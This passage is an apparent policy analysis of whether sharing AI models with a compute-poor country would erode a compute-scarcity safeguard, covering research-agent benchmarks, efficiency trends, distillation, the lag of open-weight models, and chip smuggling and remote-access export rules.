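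None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that didn't already exist in the literature. And although the models reached a given result with less and less compute, their final results improved far more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. These findings are somewhat reassuring for a provider that worries about how capable B's models could ever become, but much less so for one that wants to keep its lead, because a follower mostly needs to reproduce results that others have already reached.

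### Predicting results and thinking longer

The surest way to avoid running an experiment is to know its result in advance. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the earlier runs. Models have now closed about half the gap between the error of a naive guess (the last score in the same run) and the error that random variation makes unavoidable. On the current trend, they would not close 90% of it until late 2030. Models are therefore getting better at predicting results much more slowly than at choosing experiments, and this test covered only small experiments. No one has measured whether agents can extrapolate from small runs to frontier-sized ones. That ability would help a compute-poor recipient more than anything else on the list.

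Agents can also think more so that they need fewer experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made the older Opus 5.0 keep reasoning while its experiments ran, it began writing down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping a run. It got about 1.4 times as much from each hour of compute, though the interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes no gain, and it cost 53% more money. Under hosted access this favours B, because the extra thinking uses A's chips and the experiments it saves would have used B's. A would in effect be lending B compute, even if it thought it was sharing only labour.

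### Where agents waste compute

*RSI Arena* (2026), another test with a fixed compute budget, suggests that results depend heavily on which agent uses the compute. Ten agents each had up to 1,000 GPU-hours to train a language model. Those that used more did not generally produce better models, with a correlation of −0.21 between GPU-hours and human ratings. Gemini 3.8 Flash used 19 GPU-hours, and people preferred its model to those of two agents that had used about 1,000 each. The test compared different agents, so it doesn't show that a given agent would gain nothing from more chips.

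*Athanor* (2026) supports the safeguard on another point. Its agents ran a four-day campaign to improve a model after its initial training, at a cost of about $11,800. The agents' inference accounted for 9% of that cost, and the experiments for nearly all the rest. GPUs sat idle waiting for an agent less than 1% of the time. More agents, or faster ones, would have sped up the campaign very little, which matches the prediction in step 4 of the safeguard.

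Finding bugs before a job runs seems to have limited value. Of the 5,391 GPU jobs in *RSI Arena*, 6% failed and another 8% were cancelled, so an agent that foresaw every such problem would have saved at most about a seventh of the jobs. These figures would not include bugs that spoil a result without stopping the job. Better scheduling may save more. *ComputeWise* (2026) found that of 24 runs that kept their GPUs at least 90% busy, 16 still took at least 25% longer than necessary. Better planning removed about 90% of the avoidable delay across 26 combinations of model and task. But the tasks were chosen because waste persisted in them, and the saving was in time rather than GPU-hours.

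### Agents inside the laboratories

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, reports results from a real laboratory. It puts the unaided success rate of OpenAI's agents at 46% in October on delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the mix of tasks changed over this period, so the rise may simply reflect researchers learning what to delegate.

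Success also varied widely with the kind of work. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. Watching a training run can save experiment compute, because somebody can stop a bad run sooner. Better inference code lets the agents themselves run on less compute, which is what raises X in Tadepalli's model, but agents are still weak at writing that code.

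The median OpenAI researcher's agent use came to $2,400 a day at list prices. That would rent 40 H100s around the clock at the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assumed. List prices are presumably well above the cost of the computing, so suppose each researcher's agents actually use ten H100s. If B had 10,000 AI researchers using agents at this rate on its own chips, the agents would take up 100,000 H100-equivalents, a tenth of everything B owns. For A, which has ten times the chips, the same use would take up a hundredth.

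The value of the agents' work is harder to estimate. The Rundown AI reports that they ran for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. If each of those were worth a fifth of a human workday, X would be slightly larger than L at OpenAI, but nobody has measured how much human work an agent workday is worth. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team for three months of access to frontier agents. On a simple reading, agents make the remaining 60% as productive as the full team, a gain of about two thirds, which is far below the fourfold gain in Anthropic's survey.

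METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure the effect on a whole laboratory, and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier pace. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration, was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, and saw no obvious bottleneck for the next year. But the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other laboratories, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The lack of an obvious bottleneck at such a well-equipped laboratory is also weak evidence about a recipient with a tenth of the chips.

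Epoch AI's tests suggest that research judgement is still the models' weak point. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave models real tasks from Epoch's own work, such as planning research projects, and graded them by the standard Epoch expects of its staff. In the November update, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of six models met that standard on any task. On research work they reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. TasteVal's transcripts show a similar fault. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, whereas the best human experts first measured how much results varied by chance and then ignored improvements smaller than that. A laboratory with spare chips can tolerate such mistakes, but a recipient short of compute cannot easily replace the experiments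 it uses on each false lead.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, weighed the evidence in August 2026, before most of these measurements appeared. It found rapid progress in software engineering, and signs of fast but less certain progress in "research taste", the judgement of which experiments are worth trying. In one open-ended safety project, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, against 23% for two human researchers with a similar amount of time. IFP thought the evidence of faster progress overall was thin, because Anthropic's benchmarks showed a steeper trend but Epoch AI's independent ones did not. It also warned that progress could slow if data ran short, or if skills learned on checkable problems failed to carry over to messier ones.

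IFP nonetheless recommended stronger controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to extend the American lead, and using the dialogue with China to draw up joint guidelines. The first recommendation works only if scarcity still slows a rival whose agents keep improving. IFP also cites a simple METR forecast that AI will automate over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. If that is right, α will pass the threshold of almost any laboratory, and who gains will depend on how much compute each has and how it is used.

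### What a provider should test before sharing

The provider should worry least about the range of tasks a model can do. Once B's agents can do more tasks than B has compute for, being able to do further tasks adds nothing, and extra or faster agents add little if experiments already keep the chips busy. If B holds the weights, agents that need less compute gradually raise B's limit. If A hosts the model, the quota A sets matters more than how much compute the agents need.

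Better judgement about experiments weakens the safeguard at every value of σ. So before making an offer, A should compare the model with the best open-weight alternative on a test like TasteVal, using B's chip budget. General benchmarks and coding tests could miss a large difference in experimental judgement, or suggest one that isn't there. A small gap in judgement would be reassuring even if the model were much better at writing software. If the gap were large, A could still offer the model for use in hospitals and schools and refuse to let it plan AI experiments, though B's researchers would have good reason to disguise their questions. Because the multiplier has been doubling every few months, A would have to repeat the test with each new model it shared.

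Skill at extrapolating from small runs deserves a separate test. If B could learn from small experiments what A learns from huge ones, its shortage of compute for experiments would mostly stop mattering. B would still have to train the final model on its own chips, and choosing experiments well could only help there by finding methods that get more out of each operation the chips perform.

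## How efficiency gains let the same chips do more

New methods that get more out of each operation appear every year. B would get most of them whether or not A shared a model, so those are not uplift from the bargain. They still weaken the safeguard, because step 3 requires B to stay short of compute for as long as the agreement matters, and the chips B owns when it signs will do more work three years later.

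How much more the same chips can do depends on the task. Efficiency gains may reduce the compute a developer needs to train a model of a given ability, to run the finished model, or to copy abilities from a stronger model's outputs (distillation). These savings have different causes and grow at different speeds, and only distillation depends directly on what A shares.

### Training a model of a given ability

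A better design, a better training recipe or cleaner data lets a developer train an equally capable model with fewer operations. For several years the standard estimate of this saving came from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), or fell 2.7-fold each year. They also looked for improvements that help large training runs more than small ones, and concluded that their effect was negligible.

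Later experiments contradict that conclusion. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retrained old and new designs instead of comparing published models. They undid a small transformer's improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch to transformers from LSTMs (the earlier standard design), reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Even allowing for better data and other untested changes, the total gain for small models was under a hundredfold, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues' trend implies over the same period.

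Scale explains most of the difference, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year, at 2023 compute levels. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from the transformer and a later correction to the balance between model size and training data, both of which help more at larger scale. Improvements that help equally at every scale together give only a 2.6-fold gain. For a developer training at 10^16 FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have produced a gain of about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from better hardware.

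The figures for large runs are extrapolations. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the conclusions extend to about five orders of magnitude more compute than the team used. The experiments also left out improvements in data and everything since 2023.

How far this protects A depends on how little compute B has. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review from February 2026, gives the transformer's measured advantage as 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16, or about 2.6 times more for each tenfold increase in compute. If that trend continued, a country with a tenth of A's training compute would still get almost 40% of A's gain from a similar invention. University groups and hobbyists have too little compute to benefit, but B, with a million H100-equivalents, would lose only part of the gain.

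It could lose more if future inventions depend more strongly on scale. Cunningham and colleagues compare two formulas for a model's capability, C, given the quality of the algorithms, A, and training compute, T. The usual one is C = A × T, in which algorithms that are ten times better are worth ten times the compute to everybody. The extreme alternative is C = min(A, T) × T, in which better algorithms add nothing once A exceeds T, until the developer gets more compute. But they say the evidence could also mean that researchers found algorithms suited to large scale because growing compute made those the ones worth looking for. A country with a fixed stock of chips would have reason to look for different algorithms.

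Recent estimates of the overall rate are mostly higher than older ones. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates about 3.5-fold a year, based on the relation between training compute and the length of task a model can complete. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, gives much higher figures. For each level of ability, it identifies the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model, and fits a line through them. Between 2023 and 2025, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year by the median of these lines and 60-fold by a weighted average. The post's forecast for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

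Epoch AI's review gives a best guess that training efficiency improves tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50 times, but acknowledges that the evidence is poor. Developers seldom publish their training compute, some trend lines rest on a handful of models, and a model tuned to do well on benchmarks looks more efficient than it is. A tenfold annual gain would also make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, although the two designs are not very different. The review suggests that better data, much of it written or filtered by other models, accounts for a large part of the improvement. If so, the shared model could raise B's training efficiency by preparing data, and that part of the gain would count as uplift.

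B may also have to wait for ideas that A's companies keep secret. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how developers with small budgets catch up, acknowledges that proprietary methods could slow them substantially, though they still catch up in the long run if some progress is shared. Handing over weights would reveal some of those methods, because anyone who holds the weights can see how the model is built, while hosted access would keep the design hidden.

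### Running a finished model

Inference gets cheaper when a smaller model can do the work of a larger one, when only part of a model has to run for each word, or when better software keeps the chips busier. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured the trend by multiplying the amount of text each model processed on a benchmark by the lowest rate any supplier charged for it. In data from April 2024 to November 2025, the price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year.

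Some of the fall in price came from cheaper chips and thinner profit margins. To exclude the effect of margins, the team looked only at open-weight models, which sell at close to cost because any supplier can offer them. They then divided out the falling price of hardware. The remaining gain, about threefold a year, is their estimate of software progress. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the estimate was 3.2-fold, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8.

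Prices fell fastest for the abilities that models had reached most recently. The price of models in the highest band of GPQA scores fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for those in the lowest band. But the cost of running the best model at the time rose between 3- and 18-fold a year, because the best models became larger and reasoned at greater length. B's chips could therefore run more and more copies of the model it received at the signing, but fewer copies of each new model that A handed over.

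A has some control over how efficiently the shared model runs. A developer can use extra compute in training to make a model need less compute to run, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that using 10 to 100 times more training compute cuts inference compute by about a factor of 10. If A hands over the weights of such a model, B benefits from training compute it does not have. The original large model would be just as capable but would need many more of B's chips.

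### How long a tenfold shortage lasts

Suppose a fixed stock of chips becomes more efficient at a continuous rate g, so that each year it does e^g times as much as the year before. After t years it does e^(gt) times today's work. It matches what a stock R times larger does today when e^(gt) = R, which gives

t = ln(R) / g

A has ten times as many chips as B, so R is 10 and ln(R) is 2.3. The last section used Tadepalli's rate of 2.5-fold a year, which is based on several studies pooled together. That rate corresponds to a g of 0.92, with a range from 0.42 to 2.02. At the central rate, B's chips would be able to do what A's do today in 2.5 years, within the term of a three-year agreement. Across the range of g, this would take between 1.1 and 5.5 years.

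That rate combines evidence about inference with evidence about training. Tadepalli wants to measure inference efficiency and gives half the weight to the price data from *The Price of Progress*. The other half is split equally among three training estimates: Ho and colleagues' estimate for language models, an estimate for image recognition, and the small part of Gundlach and colleagues' gains that does not depend on scale. The combined rate therefore gives neither the time B needs to train A's current model nor the time it needs to run as many copies. The inference figure alone, 1.17 a year, gives two years for running the copies. The three training figures average 0.67 a year, which gives three and a half years for training the model.

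The estimates disagree far more than the pooled range suggests.

| Estimate | What gets cheaper | Annual gain | Years for B's chips to match what A's do today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, gains independent of scale | Training | 1.1-fold | 26 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, all gains at the 2023 frontier | Training | 2.1-fold | 3.1 |
| Tadepalli, pooled | Mixed | 2.5-fold | 2.5 |
| Ho and colleagues | Training | 2.7-fold | 2.3 |
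| *The Price of Progress* | Inference | 3.2-fold | 2.0 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Training | 3.5-fold | 1.8 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | Training | 10-fold | 1.0 |
| MIRI, 2023–2025 | Training | 16- to 60-fold | 0.6–0.8 |

The 26 years in the first row would apply if B could use only improvements that work equally well at every scale. That is unlikely, since B starts with enough compute to benefit from many of the others. The last row is also doubtful, because it describes how fast followers reproduced abilities that leaders had already reached, and a follower might not keep up that pace on its own.

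Efficiency gains loosen the cap of 10^27 FLOP on B's training runs in the same way. At the average of the three training figures, a run of that size three years from now would produce a model that takes more than 7 × 10^27 FLOP to train today. At Epoch AI's best guess, that model would take 10^30 FLOP today. A provider that wants an absolute ceiling on what B can build would have to lower the cap as efficiency improves, and nobody can agree on a schedule for lowering it without first agreeing on g.

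The formula also assumes that B gets no more chips, and it compares B's future with A's present, even though A will also advance during those 2.5 years.

### Wider access and a moving frontier

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate an access effect from a performance effect, adapting a distinction that *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) drew for training data. The access effect is that a given ability takes less compute over time, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a given amount of compute yields a more capable model, which also helps the developers with the most compute. In their illustration, the largest investor reaches a capability first and has gone well beyond it by the time a developer with a moderate budget reaches it.

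Through the access effect, efficiency gains eventually bring any fixed level of ability within B's reach, so under the bargain compute scarcity can only delay B's progress to that level. The performance effect can preserve or widen A's lead. If both countries' chips become 2.5 times as productive each year, A still has ten times as much effective compute as B, and its advantage grows if the gains favour large scale.

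When DeepSeek released models that came close to American ones at lower cost, many people concluded that export controls on chips had failed. In early 2025, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the controls mattered more than before. He guessed that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, which would put DeepSeek's costs roughly on trend. In his view, smarter models are so valuable that companies spend all the savings from efficiency on training them instead of buying fewer chips. Better methods therefore make each chip more valuable, and the side with millions of chips keeps its advantage. He added that DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 advanced chips, perhaps a third to a half as many as a major American laboratory, so its success showed little about what a laboratory could do with far fewer.

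Amodei runs a company that competes with DeepSeek, but his reasoning about the lead holds. It doesn't reassure us about the ceiling. He hoped in the essay that a temporary lead might become a lasting one if AI systems helped to build better ones, but a provider that has agreed to share those systems has less reason to hope for this.

### How far behind the followers are

If scarce compute held followers back as much as these arguments suggest, laboratories with fewer chips should trail by a long way. Open-weight models offer a rough test, because the best of them come from Chinese companies subject to American chip controls. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available proprietary model first matched each leading open-weight model's score on a combined benchmark. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot,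 was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026, up from 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November.

Epoch AI found that open models lagged frontier models by an average of four months from January to May 2026, or six months if an open model had to have a strictly higher estimated score to count as having caught up. The average from January 2023 to October 2025 was three months. In *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, puts the lag at 4.4 months on METR's measure of task length.

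These figures probably understate how far the followers lag. Developers can tune their models to benchmarks whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* gives a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports a longer lag in hacking skills than the general index shows. The leaders also keep some of their strongest models unreleased, so comparisons like these leave out part of their lead.

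Even a lag of eight to ten months is shorter than you would expect from the compute gap. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, is 6.6 × 10^25, about eleven times as much. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and GPT-5 scored 150, a difference well within the margin of error. If efficiency improves for everyone at Tadepalli's pooled rate, and the leaders' training runs also grow 4.5-fold a year, as they did before 2024, a follower with an eleventh of the compute should be about a year behind, twice as long as Moonshot took.

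Several things could explain the difference. Epoch AI's figure for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, may be wrong. Efficiency may be improving much faster than the pooled rate, and a 20-fold gain each year would fit these two models fairly well. Or Moonshot may have saved compute by training its model on stronger models' outputs.

Factors other than compute also separate leaders from followers. Raschka found the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind, almost twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro, even though Amazon has plenty of chips. All these data show the access effect, since a follower reached every level of ability that the leaders made public within months of its release. They also show the performance effect, since no open-weight model had taken the lead. Amodei expected export controls to widen the gap in chips greatly, but the gap in public models has so far widened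 by about a month at most, on Epoch AI's figures.

A short lag limits the uplift from sharing, because B could otherwise use a recent open-weight model, but it does not make the uplift negligible. In the last section's example, A's model scored three points above that alternative on the Epoch index. Epoch AI measured an average gap of eight points in early 2026, and Mozilla reported five in September. On the TasteVal trend, sharing would make each of B's experiments worth about 1.6 times as much with a three-point gap, 2.1 times with five points and 3.3 times with eight.

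### Copying from a stronger model

In ordinary training, a model has to learn an ability from a huge amount of text or by trial and error. In distillation, a developer gives many questions to a strong model, the teacher, and trains a weaker one, the student, on the answers. The teacher can already do the task, so the student can learn it with far less computation. If the teacher's reasoning is visible, the student can also learn the steps.

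No study gives an annual rate for this saving. Epoch AI uses the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, which kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the compute used to train its teacher. That is a saving of more than thirtyfold, although it leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Both models were also tiny by today's standards, so the result shows that such a saving is possible but does not predict how much B would save on a frontier model.

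According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), the White House issued a memorandum before the May 2026 summit alleging that foreign actors, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. The memorandum called for AI companies and government agencies to share intelligence about the campaigns. During the summit, Anthropic published a paper warning that Chinese laboratories could come within a few months of American ones through large-scale distillation, loopholes in export controls and the use of computing power abroad. Both the White House and Anthropic want tighter restrictions on China, and Fudan's account of the two documents gives no figures for how many queries the campaigns involved or how much they improved any model.

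If the allegations are right, the measured lag already includes the effect of distillation without permission, so it makes laboratories short of compute look more capable on their own than they are. Official access would then add less than it would for a country that had never distilled this way. Still, B would no longer need false accounts or intermediaries, and could openly request as many answers as A's quota allowed.

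Distillation undermines step 2 of the safeguard, the claim that a shared model supplies labour but no compute for training. The answers B collects from the model substitute for training compute, because B would otherwise have to use many more operations to reach the same ability. Under hosted access, A's own chips produce those answers. The cap on training runs would not catch this either, because distillation keeps the student model's training run small.

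Distillation also makes hosting a model more like handing it over. If B trains a student model on the hosted model's answers, the student runs on B's chips, remains there after A ends the service, and may lack A's safeguards. The copy would be incomplete, and A could make it worse by hiding the model's reasoning and limiting the number of queries. But the hospitals and ministries that the bargain is meant to serve would send millions of ordinary questions, and B could train on those answers too.

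A student model is seldom much more capable than its teacher, so distillation threatens A's lead more than it raises the limit on what B can build. How much B gains depends on which model A offers. B can already distil open-weight models without permission, and the best of these are only a few months behind A's best public model, so access to that model would save B roughly those few months. If A offered an unreleased model, B could copy abilities that open-weight models would not have until much later.

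## How a recipient gets more compute than the bargain assumed

Country B's chips will do more work each year even if it never adds another, but it probably will add more. The last section's estimate of how long a tenfold shortage lasts left this out. If B's stock of chips grows at a continuous rate h while efficiency improves at rate g, the formula becomes

t = ln(R) / (g + h)

With efficiency improving 2.5-fold a year and B's stock of chips fixed, B's chips can do what A's do today after 2.5 years. The time falls to about 1.7 years if B's stock grows by half each year, and to 1.25 years if it also grows 2.5-fold a year.

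B could buy more chips without breaking its word, because in the imaginary bargain it promised to cap its training runs and let inspectors into its largest data centres, but not to limit its chip purchases. Some of the new chips may also be undeclared compute, meaning computing power that B can use but A has not counted.

China is the best-documented case, because the United States has restricted its supply of advanced AI chips since October 2022. Chinese developers have smuggled chips, rented them abroad, bought weaker ones under licence and used domestically made ones. In the interview *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang* (Leong, 2026), a journalist who covers the trade for *The Information* discusses why DeepSeek and Moonshot now have more money than compute to spend it on. These companies could therefore pay for more compute if any of these routes opened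 wider.

### Smuggled chips

Smuggling usually begins when a company in a country where Nvidia can sell its best chips places an ordinary-looking order for servers for a data centre there. The company then sends some or all of the servers on to China. According to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026), most of the alleged cases involved a little-known company that ordered and received far more chips than it had any clear use for.

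In the largest prosecution so far, American prosecutors in March 2026 charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two others with conspiring to divert servers to China. The main allegation, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), is that a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and that a substantial portion ended up in China. No court has convicted the defendants. Grunewald gives a reason to doubt that the servers stayed where they were supposed to: the reported buyer, a Bangkok firm called OBON, would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. In Singapore, the head of one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in the region has pleaded not guilty to running a smuggling operation. In May 2026, Fortune (2026) described a growing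 list of such cases, despite the chip industry's compliance programmes meant to prevent them.

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so every total is an extrapolation. The best-known early estimate comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). The report uses a probabilistic model based on known cases to estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At that median, smuggled chips made up 10% (range 1–40%) of the training compute that China acquired that year and 6% (range 1–30%) of the inference compute (CNAS, 2025).

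Epoch AI has since tried two other methods. One adds up public allegations of diverted or missing chips, excluding attempts known to have failed, and reaches almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI treats this total as one that could be too high or too low, partly because courts have yet to confirm most of the allegations. The other method estimates resale volume from press reports of the number of vendors and the size of their deals. SoftwareSeni gives Epoch AI's overall range as 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of roughly 660,000. If that median and the CNAS median are both right, about half a million H100-equivalents arrived outside 2024, presumably most of them in 2025. The two estimates are not fully independent, though, because Epoch AI's resale method uses earlier CNAS work.

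SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chip production, gives a higher figure. In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel and colleagues, 2026), it estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, not counting the weaker chips Nvidia designed to comply with American rules. If an H100 with its share of servers and cooling draws 1.4 kilowatts, that is about 1.1 million H100s, and newer chips would do more work for the same power. The estimate comes from a model that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers, so outsiders cannot easily check it.

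Some of the evidence is in public trade statistics. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made. A server made in Taiwan and shipped to China through Malaysia therefore appears in Taiwan's statistics as an export to Malaysia and in China's as an import from Taiwan. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) found that the value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. Ordinary servers, which are legal to ship, account for part of the gap. But the servers that came through Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is what an AI server costs.

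Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, that would buy about 220,000 chips. If all were Nvidia B300s, each of which does roughly two and a half times the work of an H100, they would equal around half a million H100s. In the imaginary bargain, that would increase B's stock by half in one year.

Black-market prices suggest that the controls restrict supply. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that the price of a rack of B300s rose to $2.8 million in early November 2026. Buyers would not pay so much if chips were plentiful, but the high price also makes smuggling more profitable. AsiaOne reports that traders had begun to stockpile restricted chips because they expected a crackdown. It also reports that a university with close ties to China's army bought Nvidia H200s in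 October despite being on an American blacklist.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, insisted for years that there was no evidence of smuggling. He testified at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company.

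How much smuggling could grow during an agreement depends heavily on a few intermediaries. People who know Alice Huang, a former executive at the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, say she helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips, worth at least $7.5 billion. If that is true, one network supplied more chips than CNAS's median estimate for all smuggling in 2024. A provider could reduce smuggling substantially by shutting down a network of that size, but it could also fail to detect one.

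### Chips rented abroad

A developer can also leave the chips where they are and rent time on them. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, concluded that supplying computing capacity over a network was not an export. It confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore serve a Chinese company with chips that nobody was allowed to ship to China, although the company could not own them. According to CM Trade Law, guidance from May 2026 confirmed that exporters need a licence to supply a Chinese company's subsidiaries anywhere in the world.

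Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, put servers in Southeast Asian data centres, and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Alibaba also reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral, which makes it hard to tell who controlled the chips.

It is also unclear where all the chips went. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 chips but not the other 50,000. Two of the eight data-centre operators Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. Rental and smuggling can therefore be hard to tell apart, because a company that rents out most of its servers could ship the rest to China.

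The American government examined renting more closely in the summer of 2026. In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest American systems. A White House official accused the company of illegally obtaining Nvidia's best chips and of also using them remotely through a party in Thailand. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how BIS's enforcement staff then began to compile two lists, one of countries with black markets that send chips into China and the other of countries where Chinese companies use chips remotely. The second list was unusual because remote use was legal. It was also unclear whether BIS could regulate remote use, since Congress had given the bureau its powers with physical goods in mind. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would settle the question, had passed the House of Representatives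 in January by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate has not acted on it.

By November companies were imposing limits before the law required them. Nvidia said it would not sell to cloud companies that rented more than half of their chips to Chinese customers. A scandal over Jensen Huang's ties to Alice Huang then made new restrictions look more likely, and Chinese developers hurried to reserve overseas computing capacity.

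The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), came in the middle of the month. It avoids the doubt about the bureau's powers by regulating the chips instead of the cloud service. Whether an exporter needs a licence to supply a data centre that gives Chinese companies "significant" compute depends on what the exporter knows. The requirement also applies when an existing data centre later takes on such customers. The rule treats companies from Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo the same way.

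"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster. Regulators calculate a chip's total processing performance by multiplying the trillions of operations it can do each second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it about 16,000 units. The threshold is therefore around 750 H100s, either in one data centre or across several linked to work as a unit.

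That many chips, at 40% of their peak speed, would take more than a century to complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP, B's cap. They would take about seven months to perform the 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates was used to train Kimi K2.5. The rule therefore makes it very hard to rent enough chips for a frontier training run without a licence. It restricts experiments less, because a laboratory can spread them over many small jobs. A developer could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres without triggering the requirement, though it would have to find ten willing operators. Since the safeguard depends mainly on experiment compute, this gap matters more for the bargain than it might for export controls in general.

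The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever uses them, because someone there might pass them on. (The same document formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule of 2025, which set country caps that the government never enforced.) Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt in those five countries if they meet reporting requirements. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, are also exempt. A provider could have trouble policing this second exemption, since the same chips can train language models.

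Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". This threat should work on an operator that wants to buy Nvidia's next chips, but it may not worry one that has all the chips it needs. Another reason for caution is that the Commerce Department, which has to enforce the rule, may not have wanted it. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* reports that Chris McGuire, the former official who wants tighter controls, called this unprecedented and told *The Wall Street Journal* that Commerce had resisted "to the bitter end".

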